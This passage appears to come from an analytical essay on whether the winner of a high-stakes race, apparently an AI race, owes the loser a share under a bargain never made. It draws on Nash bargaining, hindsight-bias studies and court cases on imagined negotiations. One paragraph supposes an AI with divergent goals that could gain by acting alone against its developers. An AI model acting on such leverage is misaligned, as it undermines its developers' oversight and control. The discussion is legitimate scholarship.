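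One prompt told the models to find the relevant rule and apply it. Another told them to list everyone affected and the possible actions, and to simulate a negotiation among all these people with perfect information and unlimited time. A third asked the models to choose between these two methods, and a fourth asked only for an answer.

Models that followed rules did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly perfect scores on both, but wrote the most text. When models could choose a method, they mostly used rules for easy stories and more often simulated a negotiation for hard ones, which kept their scores high with less text. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to retrieve the email when it followed the rule or answered without guidance, but decided to retrieve it after simulating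 a negotiation.

These high scores show that the models could apply the theory to clear cases, but not that they judged as people would. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for exactly that.

The negotiation prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would set no precedent. This excluded an obvious reason for Chloe to refuse. She might be happy for an assistant to open this one email but not want it to search her private files whenever it predicts that she would agree. To weigh that objection, the models would have had to consider the policy as well as the single case.

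Researchers also disagree about how well the underlying theory describes people. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that how much thinking people are able to do does not by itself determine which method of moral judgement they use.

Like Dworkin's unconscious patient, Hank's neighbour and Chloe would probably agree now if someone could ask them, but the winner of the race may well refuse. Someone who is good at predicting Chloe's consent may therefore have no view about whether the winner is bound by an agreement it would now reject.

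### When one side has more power

A tacit agreement can be easy to find even when power is very unequal, because a servant knows exactly what a despot wants. It is harder to tell what two people would agree to when one has only a moderate advantage.

Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, ran five experiments with 3,025 participants. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they do nothing, so he is in the weaker bargaining position. Across stories like this, participants thought it less appropriate for the weaker party to ask the stronger one to do the unpleasant job than the reverse. They also judged a refusal by the weaker party more harshly.

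People may apply a different standard when they don't see a situation as a negotiation. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports that people across diverse cultures think it fair to favour the side with more power when the parties are bargaining, but the disadvantaged side when they are not. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, by Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, also suggests that judgements depend on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. The two rivals' case could count as bargaining or not, since the loser appeals to a bargain that they never negotiated.

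People who agree that the case is a bargain may still disagree on the terms. In Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments, judgements seemed to depend on which party was stronger but not on how much stronger it was. People who judge the race in the same way might agree that a favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning should get more than half, but they would not be able to use their sense of fairness to decide between 6,000 units and 9,000.

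## Judging relative bargaining power once the outcome is known

If a sense of fairness can't settle how much a stronger party deserves, the winner of the race has to estimate how strong each side was. Even after choosing a date for the imagined talks, such as the day before the race began, it must work out who would have had the stronger bargaining position then, while already knowing who won.

### What makes a bargainer strong

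*The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle* (Stone, 2024) defines bargaining power as a party's ability to make the terms of a deal serve its own aims. A party has more power when it would gain little from the deal and its counterpart would gain a lot, because it can then more credibly threaten to walk away. Stone stresses that power depends as much on perceptions as on facts. A party that convinces the other side it hardly needs a deal will get better terms even if it is bluffing.

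The models in *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) trace bargaining power to patience, the risk that talks break down, each side's options inside and outside the talks, the ability to commit, and private information. In the race, some of these sources of power would have left far more evidence than others.

| Source of power | What it means in the race | Evidence that may survive |
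|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to a deal | The odds of winning, and what a loser keeps | Budgets, output, forecasts made at the time |
| Attitude to risk | How much a side feared ending with 1 unit | Insurance it bought, gambles it took or refused |
| Patience | How long it could afford to hold out | Debts, deadlines, approaching elections |
| Ability to commit | Whether it could make a demand it could not withdraw | Laws, ratification rules, a record of keeping its word |
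| Beliefs about the other side | What it thought its rival would accept | Intelligence reports, internal memos |

Each side's alternatives to a deal are usually the best documented, because each side would have measured its own progress whether or not it expected to negotiate. Attitudes to risk are harder to recover but matter a good deal. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models a negotiation in which each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the chance that talks collapse. As under the Nash solution, the player who fears a collapse more gets the smaller share. Institutions can show that a side was able to commit itself, but not that it would have done so. Evidence of what each side believed may survive only in secret files, most of which the winner now controls.

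The Nash solution depends on the parties' alternatives only through the disagreement point. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, argue that whoever would do better in a fight should also get more of the gains from avoiding it. In their example, two siblings inherit €10. Going to court would cost €7, leaving €2 for the sibling with the better lawyer and €1 for the other. The Nash solution splits the €7 they save by settling equally, so they get €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics instead start by giving the siblings the €2 and €1 they could get in court, then ask what would happen if they fought over the remaining €7. The sibling with the better lawyer would again get twice as much as the other. Repeating this step until nothing remains gives them €6.67 and €3.33.

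The race is more complicated, because neither side values resources in proportion to their amount. To apply the idea roughly, suppose a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning had four times the underdog's weight in the Nash formula, matching its four-to-one odds. The underdog would then get about 830 units instead of 2,150.

### What a few percentage points are worth

Even if both sides agree to use the ordinary Nash solution, the terms depend heavily on the odds.

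| Winner's chance before the race | What it owes the loser | Winner's score after paying | Loser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 80 per cent | 2,150 | 3.89 | 3.33 |
| 90 per cent | 1,150 | 3.95 | 3.06 |
| 95 per cent | 620 | 3.97 | 2.79 |

Over this range, each extra percentage point on the winner's chances reduces the loser's payment by roughly 100 units. Moving from 80 to 90 per cent nearly halves the payment, yet those two forecasts would be hard to tell apart even with good records. The result of the race barely helps, because a single victory favours the higher figure by only nine to eight, the ratio of the two forecast chances of winning.

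Patience and skill can matter as much as the odds. If the odds were even but one side's patience gave it twice the weight in the Nash formula, that side would get about 6,340 units, roughly what it would get with equal patience and a 64 per cent chance of winning.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was. The classic evidence comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those also told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Another group, told falsely that the Gurkhas had won, put the chance of a Gurkha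 victory at 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those who read only the passage.

Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons across four events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its perceived odds. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

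In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still overestimated what they would have known, and in a third experiment people overestimated what others had known. A winner who sincerely tries to ignore its victory may therefore fail without noticing.

If hindsight doubled the winner's odds, a 50 per cent chance of winning would look like 66 per cent, and the winner's debt would fall from 5,000 units to about 3,500. An 80 per cent chance would look like 89 per cent, and the debt would fall from 2,150 to about 1,300. The second example probably overstates the error, because the effect in Fischhoff's study was weaker for likelier outcomes, and none of his outcomes had seemed more than 44 per cent likely beforehand. The same pattern suggests that hindsight would be most misleading after an upset.

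Fischhoff notes that some of this revision could be legitimate, since an outcome can teach people about the forces that produced it. But this does not support better terms for the winner, because the imagined negotiators would have bargained on what they believed at the time. If both had thought the race was even, the right forecast of their terms is an equal split, even if researchers later find that one side was ahead.

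FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues repeated it in Brazil with 431 participants (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025). They found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Pinto, whose 2024 replication also failed, added a study of depressive symptoms but describes the main result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two replications may not be independent.

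*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) cites evidence of the bias well beyond this one design, from many laboratory and real-world settings, including medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and court judgments. But the doubling of odds comes from short passages about unfamiliar events, so it should not be used as a fixed correction to the winner's estimate.

A related bias affects how people judge the winner's skill. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate medical decisions. Participants rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. A winner may likewise mistake a lucky choice during the race for evidence that it would have been a strong negotiator.

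### What talks would have brought out

Real negotiators test one another's alternatives. If an underdog threatened to join a third power, the favourite would have to find out whether that power was willing. Because the two rivals never talked, nobody knows whether a third power would have agreed, so the loser can now name allies it never contacted and the winner can dismiss them all.

Talks also bring out private information. Suppose the favourite knew that it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, while the underdog thought the odds were even. If each side had bargained on its own estimate, the Nash formula would have given the underdog about 3,030 units. If the favourite had proved its lead, the figure would have fallen to 2,150. But the favourite might have had to prove it by revealing research that would help the underdog catch up, so it is unclear which figure is the better forecast.

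Mutual overconfidence could have prevented a deal. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites studies showing that parties to a lawsuit often fail to settle when both are optimistic about winning. If each rival had put its own chance of winning above about 92.5 per cent, each would have demanded more than half of the total, and no terms could have satisfied both. A winner may be right that it was always certain of victory, but if the loser's files show the same confidence, the two would not have reached a deal and the winner has none to honour.

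The prospect of talks would also have changed what the two sides did beforehand. Stone gives the example of rescue at sea, where shipowners would spend more on safety equipment to avoid needing rescue if courts enforced whatever price a rescuer could extract from a sinking ship. Similarly, Forethought expects that when a temporary agreement between great powers is about to expire, each side will race to enter the next round of talks in the stronger position. Two rivals who had expected to negotiate might have spent heavily on looking like the probable winner.

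It seems best to judge bargaining power by the positions the two sides actually held, leaving out anything they might have spent to strengthen those positions before the talks. If the loser says it would have built up its strength, the winner can say the same, and no record could show which of them would have gained more.

### The winner as its own judge

A winner that benefits from a high estimate of its past chances can arrive at one honestly. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review evidence that people judge fairness in favour of their own side because they evaluate the available information selectively. In a 1995 experiment, people negotiating a lawsuit settlement were less likely to reach agreement if they knew which side they were on while they studied the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated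 the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

Possession may strengthen the bias. Gächter and Riedl found that what people felt entitled to affected their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached agreement, regardless of their legal rights. A side that has held 10,000 units for a few years may come to think of a payment to the loser as a gift.

Sharing can still be much better than not sharing despite these errors. Suppose the odds were really even, but whichever side won would sincerely believe that it had been an 80 per cent favourite and so pay only 2,150 units. Before the outcome is known, this arrangement is worth 3.61 points to each side, compared with 3.70 for an even split and 2 for no sharing. Even if the winner would put its chances at 95 per cent and pay 620 units, the arrangement is worth 3.38. With logarithmic values, most of the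 benefit of insurance comes from the first few hundred units, so the winner can have good reason to pay something even when it can't trust its estimate of how much to pay.

### Deals that Forethought would reopen

Forethought argues that both sides would have done best to agree as early as possible, but it does not suggest paying for deals that nobody made in time. While they wait, their shared estimate of the odds can move either way, but the surplus from a deal shrinks on average. For instance, if the favourite's chance is 80 per cent, the surplus is about 8,410 units. If news is equally likely to move that chance to 70 or 90 per cent, the expected surplus falls to about 7,690.

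The favourite still has some reason to wait, because its bargaining position may improve. Forethought replies that the underdog could offer it a larger share to sign now, drawn from the surplus that delay would have destroyed. So a winner can't conclude, just from having been ahead, that it would have refused a deal.

Forethought's proposals for reviewing deals in hindsight concern deals that people did make. Courts already release parties from contracts in cases of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought would consider voiding early deals about future resources on wider grounds, if at least one party had seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known at the time. It asks who would decide such cases, by what standard, and how they would distinguish a real mistake from regret about losing out. It hopes this would be easier after an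 intelligence explosion, with greater wisdom and AI systems that help judges weigh claims fairly.

A judge deciding whether to void a deal would have much the same task as the winner, since both must work out what someone could have known before the result. But the judge would be cancelling an accepted obligation, while the loser wants to create one that nobody accepted. Even signed deals may not survive a change in power. A reader of the newsletter version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warned that stronger parties have often broken their earlier promises throughout history.

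The commenter on the LessWrong version who had proposed settling such matters afterwards preferred this to locking in the details of power-sharing early. They thought signing early deals was still fine as a fallback, and conceded that some agents might not be skilled enough to manage without them when it first mattered.

### Whether power should count

Estimating bargaining power makes sense only if power should affect the terms. Esteban and Sákovics follow Thomas Hobbes in holding that any agreement the parties could reach will reflect what each could get by fighting. They present this as a description of agreements, "quite independently of the moral judgement they might deserve", and direct their moral questions at the parties' starting conditions.

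Stone shows why those conditions can matter. In the American case *Alaska Packers Association v. Domenico*, fishermen went on strike when their employer badly needed them and won a promise of higher wages, which the court refused to enforce. Stone suggests that this result is questionable if the original wages resulted from injustice, because the fishermen's brief advantage may have brought them closer to what they deserved. Knowing who was stronger during the strike isn't enough to decide whether it did.

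The winner can ignore such questions if it only needs to forecast its rival's terms, because that forecast has to account for power however it arose. But concern for the loser gives the winner no reason to concede less just because the loser's prospects were poor.

The same distinction arises when developers bargain with an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. Better security reduces what the AI could gain by acting alone, so the developers can offer it less in a deal based on power. But if they share with it because its interests matter in themselves, better security is no reason to offer less.

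Even where power should count, a party's chance of winning is not the same as the share it is due. The two are close when the favourite has an 80 per cent chance of winning, since the Nash solution then gives it 78.5 per cent of the total. But suppose the race also had a one in five chance of ruining both sides and leaving each with 1 unit. If the favourite was still four times as likely to win as the underdog, their chances would be 64 and 16 per cent. The Nash solution would then give the favourite about 6,900 units and the underdog about 3,100, nearly twice what the underdog's 16 per cent chance would suggest. The underdog does better because the shared danger gives the favourite more reason to want a deal.

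### Ways to limit the error

The best evidence of the earlier odds is a forecast that someone wrote down before the result, because memory is less reliable. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, discusses a study in which people remembered their forecasts about a trip by President Nixon as closer to what happened than they had been. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards it. A winner who says that nobody could have seen the result coming may still misremember the odds.

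Writing a forecast down does not seem to change how obvious a result feels afterwards. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than the others did. A recorded forecast is useful because other people can read it and ignore what the winner now feels.

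A forecast is less trustworthy if its author knew that it would be used to set the terms. Under the Nash solution, a side with a higher estimate of its own chances would give up less if it won and receive more if it lost, so it would gain from exaggerating its chances whether it won or lost. Forecasts made for another purpose, such as deciding how much to spend on defence, are better evidence because errors in them would have harmed the side that made them.

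An outside judge has no stake in the answer but usually knows who won. Warning judges about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, though helping them reconstruct the earlier perspective might reduce it. One possible reason warnings fail is that the bias is a by-product of learning. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, described in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people misremembered their estimates even when they had learned only about other objects of the same kind.

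A judge who relies on later histories may also absorb other people's hindsight. *I knew it all along* found that biased authors write distorted accounts, which can increase their readers' bias. Giving the judge only documents from before the race would be better. This might work for an obscure contest, but nobody could conceal the outcome of a race for nearly all the world's resources. Forethought suggests using an AI system as an arbiter for early deals, with both sides agreeing in advance on the model and the question. But the two rivals would have to agree on these after the race, when they already know which answer each would prefer.

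Stone also points out that the parties might do better overall if a well-informed, neutral third party imposed fair terms, but that courts depend on the parties for their information. In the race, most of that information would come from the winner.

If the evidence supports only a range, the winner can use that range instead of a single figure. If its chance was between 80 and 90 per cent, it owes between 1,150 and 2,150 units. Paying the higher amount lowers its score by 0.05 points and raises the loser's by 0.27, so a winner that cares even modestly about the loser should choose the top of the range. The policy argument gives weaker support for paying that much. If the true figure was 90 per cent, the extra 1,000 units are worth paying only if doing so would have made the rival about 12 percentage points more likely to keep its side of the deal.

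An equal split needs no estimate of relative bargaining power, so there is nothing to exaggerate. It is a reasonable default when the records are poor, and the winner could depart from it only on evidence from before the race. A favourite with more than about a 92.5 per cent chance of winning would give up more than it would ever have agreed to, but a lead that large is the kind most likely to have left a clear record.

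## How courts reconstruct negotiations that never took place

Judges often face the same task as the winner of the race. When someone has used a patent without a licence, or built houses where a covenant forbade them, a court may have to work out what price the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated first. The judge has no stake in the answer and can order both sides to hand over their records, so court cases show how well this can be done in fairly good conditions.

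### A royalty for plywood

In the United States, anyone who infringes a patent owes its owner at least a "reasonable royalty", meaning a reasonable fee for a licence. In *Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. United States Plywood Corporation*, Georgia-Pacific had sold grooved plywood that infringed a patent belonging to United States Plywood. It proposed a royalty of $1.50 to $3 per thousand square feet, while United States Plywood wanted at least $50. The companies agreed that the invention had no established price, so Judge Tenney (1970) listed 15 factors that could help to set the royalty, and American courts still use his list.

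| Kind of evidence | Tenney's factors | Counterpart in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Real deals | Past royalties for the patent, what the user pays for similar patents, the share of profit customary in the trade | Earlier agreements between the rivals, or between others like them |
| The parties and the licence | Whether they compete, the owner's licensing policy, what the licence covers and how long it lasts | How the rivals dealt with each other, and what exactly they would have shared |
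| The value of the invention | Its nature, its advantages over older methods, its profitability, how much the infringer used it, its effect on other sales, the part of the profit due to it | The odds of winning, and how much each side valued extra resources |
| Judgement | Expert opinion, and what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed | Expert opinion, and what two willing rivals would have agreed |

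Tenney wrote that the imagined talks "would not occur in a vacuum of pure logic". Their outcome would depend on the companies' relative bargaining strength, the profits the owner expected to lose by granting a licence, and the profits the user expected to make. He admitted that no formula could rank the 15 factors or turn them into dollars.

Judge Tenney set the royalty at $50 per thousand square feet, or $800,000 in total. An official had earlier calculated damages from Georgia-Pacific's profits on the plywood and reached only $685,837. Tenney had said that a willing user would expect to keep a reasonable profit, and in 1971 an appeal court reduced the royalty because it left Georgia-Pacific with none. Tenney was an experienced judge with full records and a long list of factors to consider, but he had imagined a deal that Georgia-Pacific would have had no reason to sign.

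### Later events and ready-made shares

American courts imagine the talks taking place just before the infringement began. They also assume that both sides know the patent is valid and that the user needs a licence, although real negotiators are often unsure of both.

Courts can use evidence from after the date of the imagined negotiation. *Sinclair Refining Co. v. Jenkins Petroleum Process Co.* (1933) concerned a patent that one oil company had allegedly promised to transfer to another. Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that when a case reaches court years later, experience can correct an uncertain forecast of what an invention was worth. He called this experience "a book of wisdom that courts may not neglect". Patent courts have relied on the case ever since to admit evidence of sales and profits that the imagined negotiators could not have known about.

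In reconstructing the deal that the rivals would have made before the race, the winner could use only some of what it learned later. Later experience might show how much good 5,000 extra units do for a side that already has 5,000, and so help estimate what the rivals stood to gain from a deal. But if the imagined negotiators also knew who would win, the future winner would refuse to sign. A court pricing a licence doesn't have this problem, because a user who learns that an invention will sell well still needs permission to use it. Even a judge who tries to use later events only as evidence of value may struggle to avoid hindsight bias.

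For many years, experts in patent cases also used a rule of thumb that gave the patent owner 25 per cent of the user's expected profit. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), a case about software that deters illegal copying, an expert started from an internal Microsoft document that valued a product key at $10 or more. He took 25 per cent of $10 and multiplied that $2.50 by about 226 million licences to get roughly $565 million. The jury awarded $388 million. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages and rejected the rule entirely. The rule gives the same share to a vital invention and a trivial one, whoever owns them. The court added that later adjustments for the facts of the case cannot fix a starting figure that had nothing to do with those facts.

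Some experts turned to the Nash bargaining solution for a more respectable starting point. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), in which Apple was the defendant on appeal, an expert estimated Apple's profit from the patented technology and cited Nash to argue that the two companies would have split it equally. He then lowered VirnetX's share to 45 per cent because it was the weaker bargainer, arriving at $588 million. The Federal Circuit objected that Nash's result depends on certain premises, which the expert had not shown to fit VirnetX and Apple. It also found his reasons for moving from 50 to 45 per cent weak.

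An expert could meet this demand for the two rivals if they had even odds, equal skill and the same logarithmic values, because an equal split then follows from symmetry and efficiency. But the example stipulates these conditions. A real winner that used an equal split because it lacked good records could not present it to a court as a finding about what the two sides would have signed.

### What one side wanted is not what both agreed

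Past licences are usually the best evidence of a royalty, but they can be misread. In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), Chief Judge Moore wrote for eight judges of the Federal Circuit, while Judges Reyna and Stark dissented in part. EcoFactor owned a patent on smart thermostats, and a jury had awarded it about $20 million from Google. Its expert had testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain rate per thermostat, and that Google would therefore have agreed to the same rate.

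The three contracts did not support him. Each company had paid a lump sum, and the rate appeared only in an opening clause recording what EcoFactor *believed* to be a reasonable royalty. Two contracts stated that the payment was not based on sales, and one added that the buyer did not accept the rate as reasonable. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the lump sums came from multiplying the rate by each buyer's past and expected sales, but neither he nor anyone else at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures.

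Moore and colleagues ordered a new trial on damages. They accepted that royalty estimates are uncertain, that the evidence may support a range, and that two experts may reach different answers from the same facts. But the expert had presented the buyers' agreement to the rate as a fact, when the contracts were good evidence only of what EcoFactor would have accepted, not of what anyone had agreed to pay. A judge should not let a jury hear such testimony without adequate support.

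Stark thought a jury could read one of the contracts differently, because the buyer might have agreed to calculate the lump sum from EcoFactor's rate while disputing that the rate was reasonable. The majority replied that the payment clause ruled out this reading. Reyna complained that the court had turned a case about expert evidence into one about the meaning of contracts, without giving EcoFactor a chance to respond.

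The distinction between an offer and an agreement matters just as much in the race. Suppose the loser produces a government paper from before the race, showing that the loser would gladly have accepted an even split. The paper is evidence of what the loser would have signed, but the winner might have held out for more.

### The price of a permission nobody sought

English courts imagine negotiations too. Lord Reed (2018), in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd*, uses the term *negotiating damages* for the sum a claimant could have charged for releasing the defendant from an obligation that the defendant instead broke. The idea grew out of cases about the use of other people's property. In an example from 1914 that Lord Reed quotes, a man takes a horse from a stable without permission, rides it and returns it unharmed. He owes the owner a reasonable hire fee, even if he argues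 that the owner has lost nothing and the horse is better for the exercise.

The best-known case is *Wrotham Park Estate v Parkside Homes* (1974). Developers built 14 houses on land where a covenant allowed building only with the approval of the neighbouring estate's owners. The houses did not reduce the estate's value, and the judge, Brightman, refused to order the demolition of homes where families already lived. He therefore asked what the estate could reasonably have charged for relaxing the covenant. He found that the owners would never have relaxed it, because they felt an obligation to existing residents, but for the calculation he assumed they were open to persuasion.

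Brightman heard evidence that owners whose land blocks a development commonly demand a third or a half of the development's value, but he awarded 5 per cent of the developers' profit. He thought this was "the most that is fair", given that the estate's owners had known the land was for sale as building land and had not objected, and that the developers had paid a price that reflected its use for housing. Lord Reed concludes that Brightman was adjusting the award for fairness as well as estimating a price. He finds the reasoning so opaque that he treats the case as having little more than historical interest.

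A few months later, a tribunal had to price the relaxation of another covenant, this time to allow six flats. It thought friendly negotiators would have split the £19,000 development value equally, and awarded £9,500. Lord Carnwath, another judge in *One Step*, remarks that it is hard to find a principle for choosing a percentage between these two results.

In the race, the same range would run from 500 to 5,000 units. Before an even race, a policy that the winner, whichever side it is, hands over only 500 units is still worth 3.34 points to each side, not far below the 3.70 of an even split.

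### Why the loser could not sue on this basis

The horse's owner and the Wrotham Park estate both had a right to refuse. In each case, someone took for nothing what the owner was entitled to charge for, and the imagined negotiation sets the charge. In a later dispute, the same estate had no right to refuse, because a local council had built on land with similar covenants under legal powers that allowed it to do so. The Court of Appeal refused to award the price that the estate could have demanded for its consent, because the council had done nothing wrong and had taken only what it was entitled to take. The estate could claim only for any fall in the value of its land.

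The winner of the race is more like the council. If it won without breaking any rules, it never needed the loser's permission, so there is no permission to price. The loser's claim concerns an insurance contract that neither side had a duty to offer.

*One Step* narrowed the practice further. Karen Morris-Garner sold her half of a business that supported young people leaving care. She received £3.15 million and promised not to compete with the business for three years. Andrea Morris-Garner made a similar promise, but the two then ran a competing business and later sold it for £12.8 million. The buyer's experts estimated its losses at £3.4 million to £4.6 million, and the fee it could have charged for releasing the pair from their promises at £5.6 million to £6.3 million. The trial judge let the buyer choose which to claim, partly because the losses were hard to prove.

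The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Lord Reed held that an imagined fee can measure the damages for a broken contract only if the breach deprived the claimant of a valuable asset, such as the right to control the use of land, an invention or confidential information. Profits lost to competition are an ordinary loss, which a court should estimate as well as it can. He also doubted that imagining a negotiation was any easier than estimating the loss, because the expert who calculated the release fee had started from the other expert's estimates of lost business and then added a complicated negotiation.

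Lord Sumption agreed with the result but would have let judges use an imagined fee more widely, as evidence of what a claimant had lost. Lord Carnwath thought this gave judges and litigants too little guidance. *The Damage in Negotiating Damages* argues that even after *One Step*, it is unclear exactly when courts will award such damages and, more importantly, why.

### Assuming that both sides would deal

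When English courts do imagine a negotiation, they assume a willing buyer and a willing seller who both act reasonably, and ignore evidence that one of them would have refused. Lord Sumption points out that they are therefore not trying to reconstruct what the actual parties would have done. Tenney used a similar test, asking what prudent companies would have agreed if both were "reasonably and voluntarily" seeking a deal.

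It makes sense for a court to assume that both parties were willing to deal, since otherwise the most stubborn owners would receive nothing. But the winner of the race cannot rely on this assumption, because the two rivals may both have been too confident of winning to accept any common terms. The willing-party test would still produce a figure in that case, even though the winner would have no deal to honour.

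The assumption has limits even in court. Lord Reed cites a 2017 case in which no reasonable person in the claimant's position would have agreed to a release at any price, so the reconstruction failed. He also warns that detailed calculations can look more precise than they are. Another judge had called the process artificial and largely a matter of impression.

Economists can make the reconstruction more orderly. The consultancy Oxera (2018) divides it into two steps. The first finds the range of acceptable terms by comparing the most that one side would have paid with the least that the other would have accepted. The second chooses a point in that range according to bargaining power. In a dispute over the initials "WWF", the World Wrestling Federation had an interest in showing that its profits came mainly from its own efforts, and the World Wide Fund for Nature in showing that association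 with wrestling would have harmed its reputation. Oxera expects economics to help with both steps but admits that the second depends more on judgement than on calculation.

### Gaps in contracts that people did make

Courts also imagine negotiations between people who signed a contract but left something out. For example, a car rental contract might extend insurance to accidents when the customer's family, employer or employees are driving, but not mention valets. If a restaurant valet then crashes the car, lawyers try to settle whether the insurance applies by asking what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of valets.

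In *Hypothetical Bargains*, Charny (1991) argues that what the parties would have agreed has no definite answer until the judge makes two choices. One is *generality*, or how closely the imagined parties should resemble the ones in court. A judge can ask what this worker and this firm would have agreed, or what workers and firms usually agree. The other is *idealization*, or how much better informed and more rational the imagined parties should be than real ones. The two choices are independent, so there are four basic versions of the test.

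Both choices can change what the winner of the race owes. If the favourite knew it had an 80 per cent chance of winning while its rival thought the odds were even, the underdog gets about 3,030 units when the judge keeps each side's own estimate, but 2,150 when the judge assumes both knew the true odds. A judge who wants one rule for every race of this kind might choose 5,000, because reliable estimates of the odds are rare.

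Charny also asks why anyone should be bound by terms they accepted only hypothetically, as Dworkin asked of Rawls. Charny looks for an answer in the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, which are to respect people's choices, to share benefits fairly and to make transactions cheaper. Courts cannot avoid the problem, because no contract is complete. Covering every possible event would cost too much, and any instructions for interpreting a contract would themselves need interpreting. A court that refuses to add a term is still applying a rule about how to treat matters the contract leaves out.

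The two rivals never signed anything, so they have no contract for a judge to complete. A court may supply a missing term because some rule is needed, but that doesn't explain why a winner should honour a deal the rivals never made.

### When the missing term is the price

Many economists say that courts should fill gaps in a contract with the term that creates the most value, since rational parties would have chosen it and adjusted the price to share the gain. But Ben-Shahar (2009) points out in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that this method doesn't help when the missing term is the price. A higher price benefits the seller exactly as much as it costs the buyer, so the parties have no common interest for a court to identify.

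In one case, two large companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore, and their formula for setting the rate stopped working. The court found that any rate from $5.00 to $7.44 per ton would be reasonable, and ordered the companies' chief executives to meet and mediate future rates.

Ben-Shahar proposes that courts set terms of this kind according to the parties' relative bargaining power. Car manufacturers, for instance, often leave the price of replacement parts out of their contracts with suppliers. There are few manufacturers and many suppliers, so a manufacturer that had raised the matter would probably have dictated a low price. He therefore thinks a court should set a low price instead of splitting the profit equally.

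He does not claim that this is fair. He mainly argues that if courts favoured weaker parties, stronger ones would write harsh terms into their contracts. Both sides would then bear the cost of drafting those terms, and weaker parties might also be humiliated by seeing them spelled out. This argument depends on people continuing to write contracts with knowledge of how courts fill gaps, so it gives the winner of a single race little reason to follow relative power.

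Ben-Shahar admits that courts cannot measure bargaining power precisely, but thinks rough judgements are often good enough. For example, when many bidders compete for one job, whoever offers the job is clearly in the stronger position. Courts already make such judgements when they decide whether a contract is grossly unfair or was made under duress, although they usually do so to protect the weaker side.

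A harder problem is that strong parties may prefer to hide their strength. A company that proves it could have dictated terms may attract an antitrust case or lose the jury's sympathy. The winner of the race, which has little to fear from regulators or juries, has the opposite incentive.

The gap can also be evidence. A strong party may have left a term out because it knew the other side would not give way on it, or because it had already used its leverage to win concessions elsewhere. If a court then awards it a favourable term, it gets something it could not have won by bargaining. Ben-Shahar concludes that judges need to ask how much power a party had over the particular term. Similarly, if the two rivals could have discussed sharing but avoided the subject, their silence may be a sign that one of them would have refused.

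He also recognises that his rule could encourage parties to spend money on becoming stronger bargainers, which often only moves gains from one side to the other. But he does not think such spending is always wasteful, because a party that expects to keep more of the gains may be more willing to invest in ways that increase the total.

### When there are no comparable deals

All of these practices work best when the judge can see what similar people really agreed. In a 1975 patent case that Lord Sumption discusses, Lord Wilberforce observed that general or hypothetical evidence is unlikely to carry much weight against evidence of actual licences. A market price also reflects many people's alternatives, patience and attitudes to risk, so a judge who can use one need not measure these separately.

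Comparable deals are hard to find even in an established industry. United States Plywood had licensed its patent to other mills, but the trial court found their circumstances too different to be relevant, according to an extract from the appeal decision on the legal database vLex. Without comparable deals, one company could propose a royalty at least 16 times the other's. In *Uniloc* and *VirnetX*, the experts' starting points largely determined their answers.

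Courts also cannot check the result. The Federal Circuit could identify bad methods in *Uniloc*, *VirnetX* and *EcoFactor*, but it could not compare any of the figures with the price the parties would really have reached. Long experience has made judges better at recognising poor arguments, but nobody can say how accurate their estimates are.

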